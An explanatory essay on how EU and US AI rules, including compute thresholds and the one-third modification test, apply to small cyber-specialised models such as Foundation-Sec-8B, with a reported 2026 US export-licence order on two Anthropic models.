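The EU's AI Act applies its rules for general-purpose models to any model that shows "significant generality" and can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidance adds a rough test, which a model meets if it took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, images or video. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks falls outside the rules even if its training exceeded that computing threshold. The duties that matter most for hacking, such as testing for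 serious risks and reducing them, apply only to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, and the Commission can also designate general-purpose models below that threshold.

Most small specialist models would count as general, because they are adapted from general models and keep most of their abilities. But the company that did the security training may have no duties. Under the Commission's guidance, whoever modifies a model normally becomes responsible for it as a new provider only if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

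Foundation-Sec-8B shows how far away that line is. A common estimate of training compute is

6 × parameters × tokens.

Meta trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens, using roughly 7 × 10²³ operations. Cisco continued the pre-training with fewer than 10 billion tokens, which took less than 0.1% as much computing. Cisco would have needed about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third of Meta's computing. Even the original Llama model was trained with less than a tenth of the computing needed for the presumption of systemic risk.

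State laws in the US set a higher threshold. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers general models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure. That is over 100 times the estimated training compute of Llama 3.1 8B, so a small cyber-specialised model falls far below it. California counts later fine-tuning towards the total, so a developer that makes a cyber variant of a covered model can't avoid the law by calling the variant a separate, specialised product.

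This gap isn't very alarming yet, because nobody has shown that a small specialised model can carry out a serious attack. A large open-weight model that someone other than its developer trains further for hacking is more worrying. Training GLM-5.3 on a few thousand exploit tasks might make it considerably more dangerous while using a tiny fraction of its original training compute. The person who did this would not normally become a provider under the Commission's one-third test, although criminal law would still apply to any attack.

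The US government has also restricted particular models directly. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before giving its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the US. Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. CyberScoop identifies the models as Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and reports that older Claude models and open-source Chinese ones could already do what had prompted the order. If so, the order took the models away from defenders without denying attackers much. By late August, Anthropic was offering Mythos 5 more widely again.

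Such an order doesn't depend on a computing threshold, so a government could apply one to a small specialist model. The government would have to act before the developer published the parameters, because a licence requirement can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.
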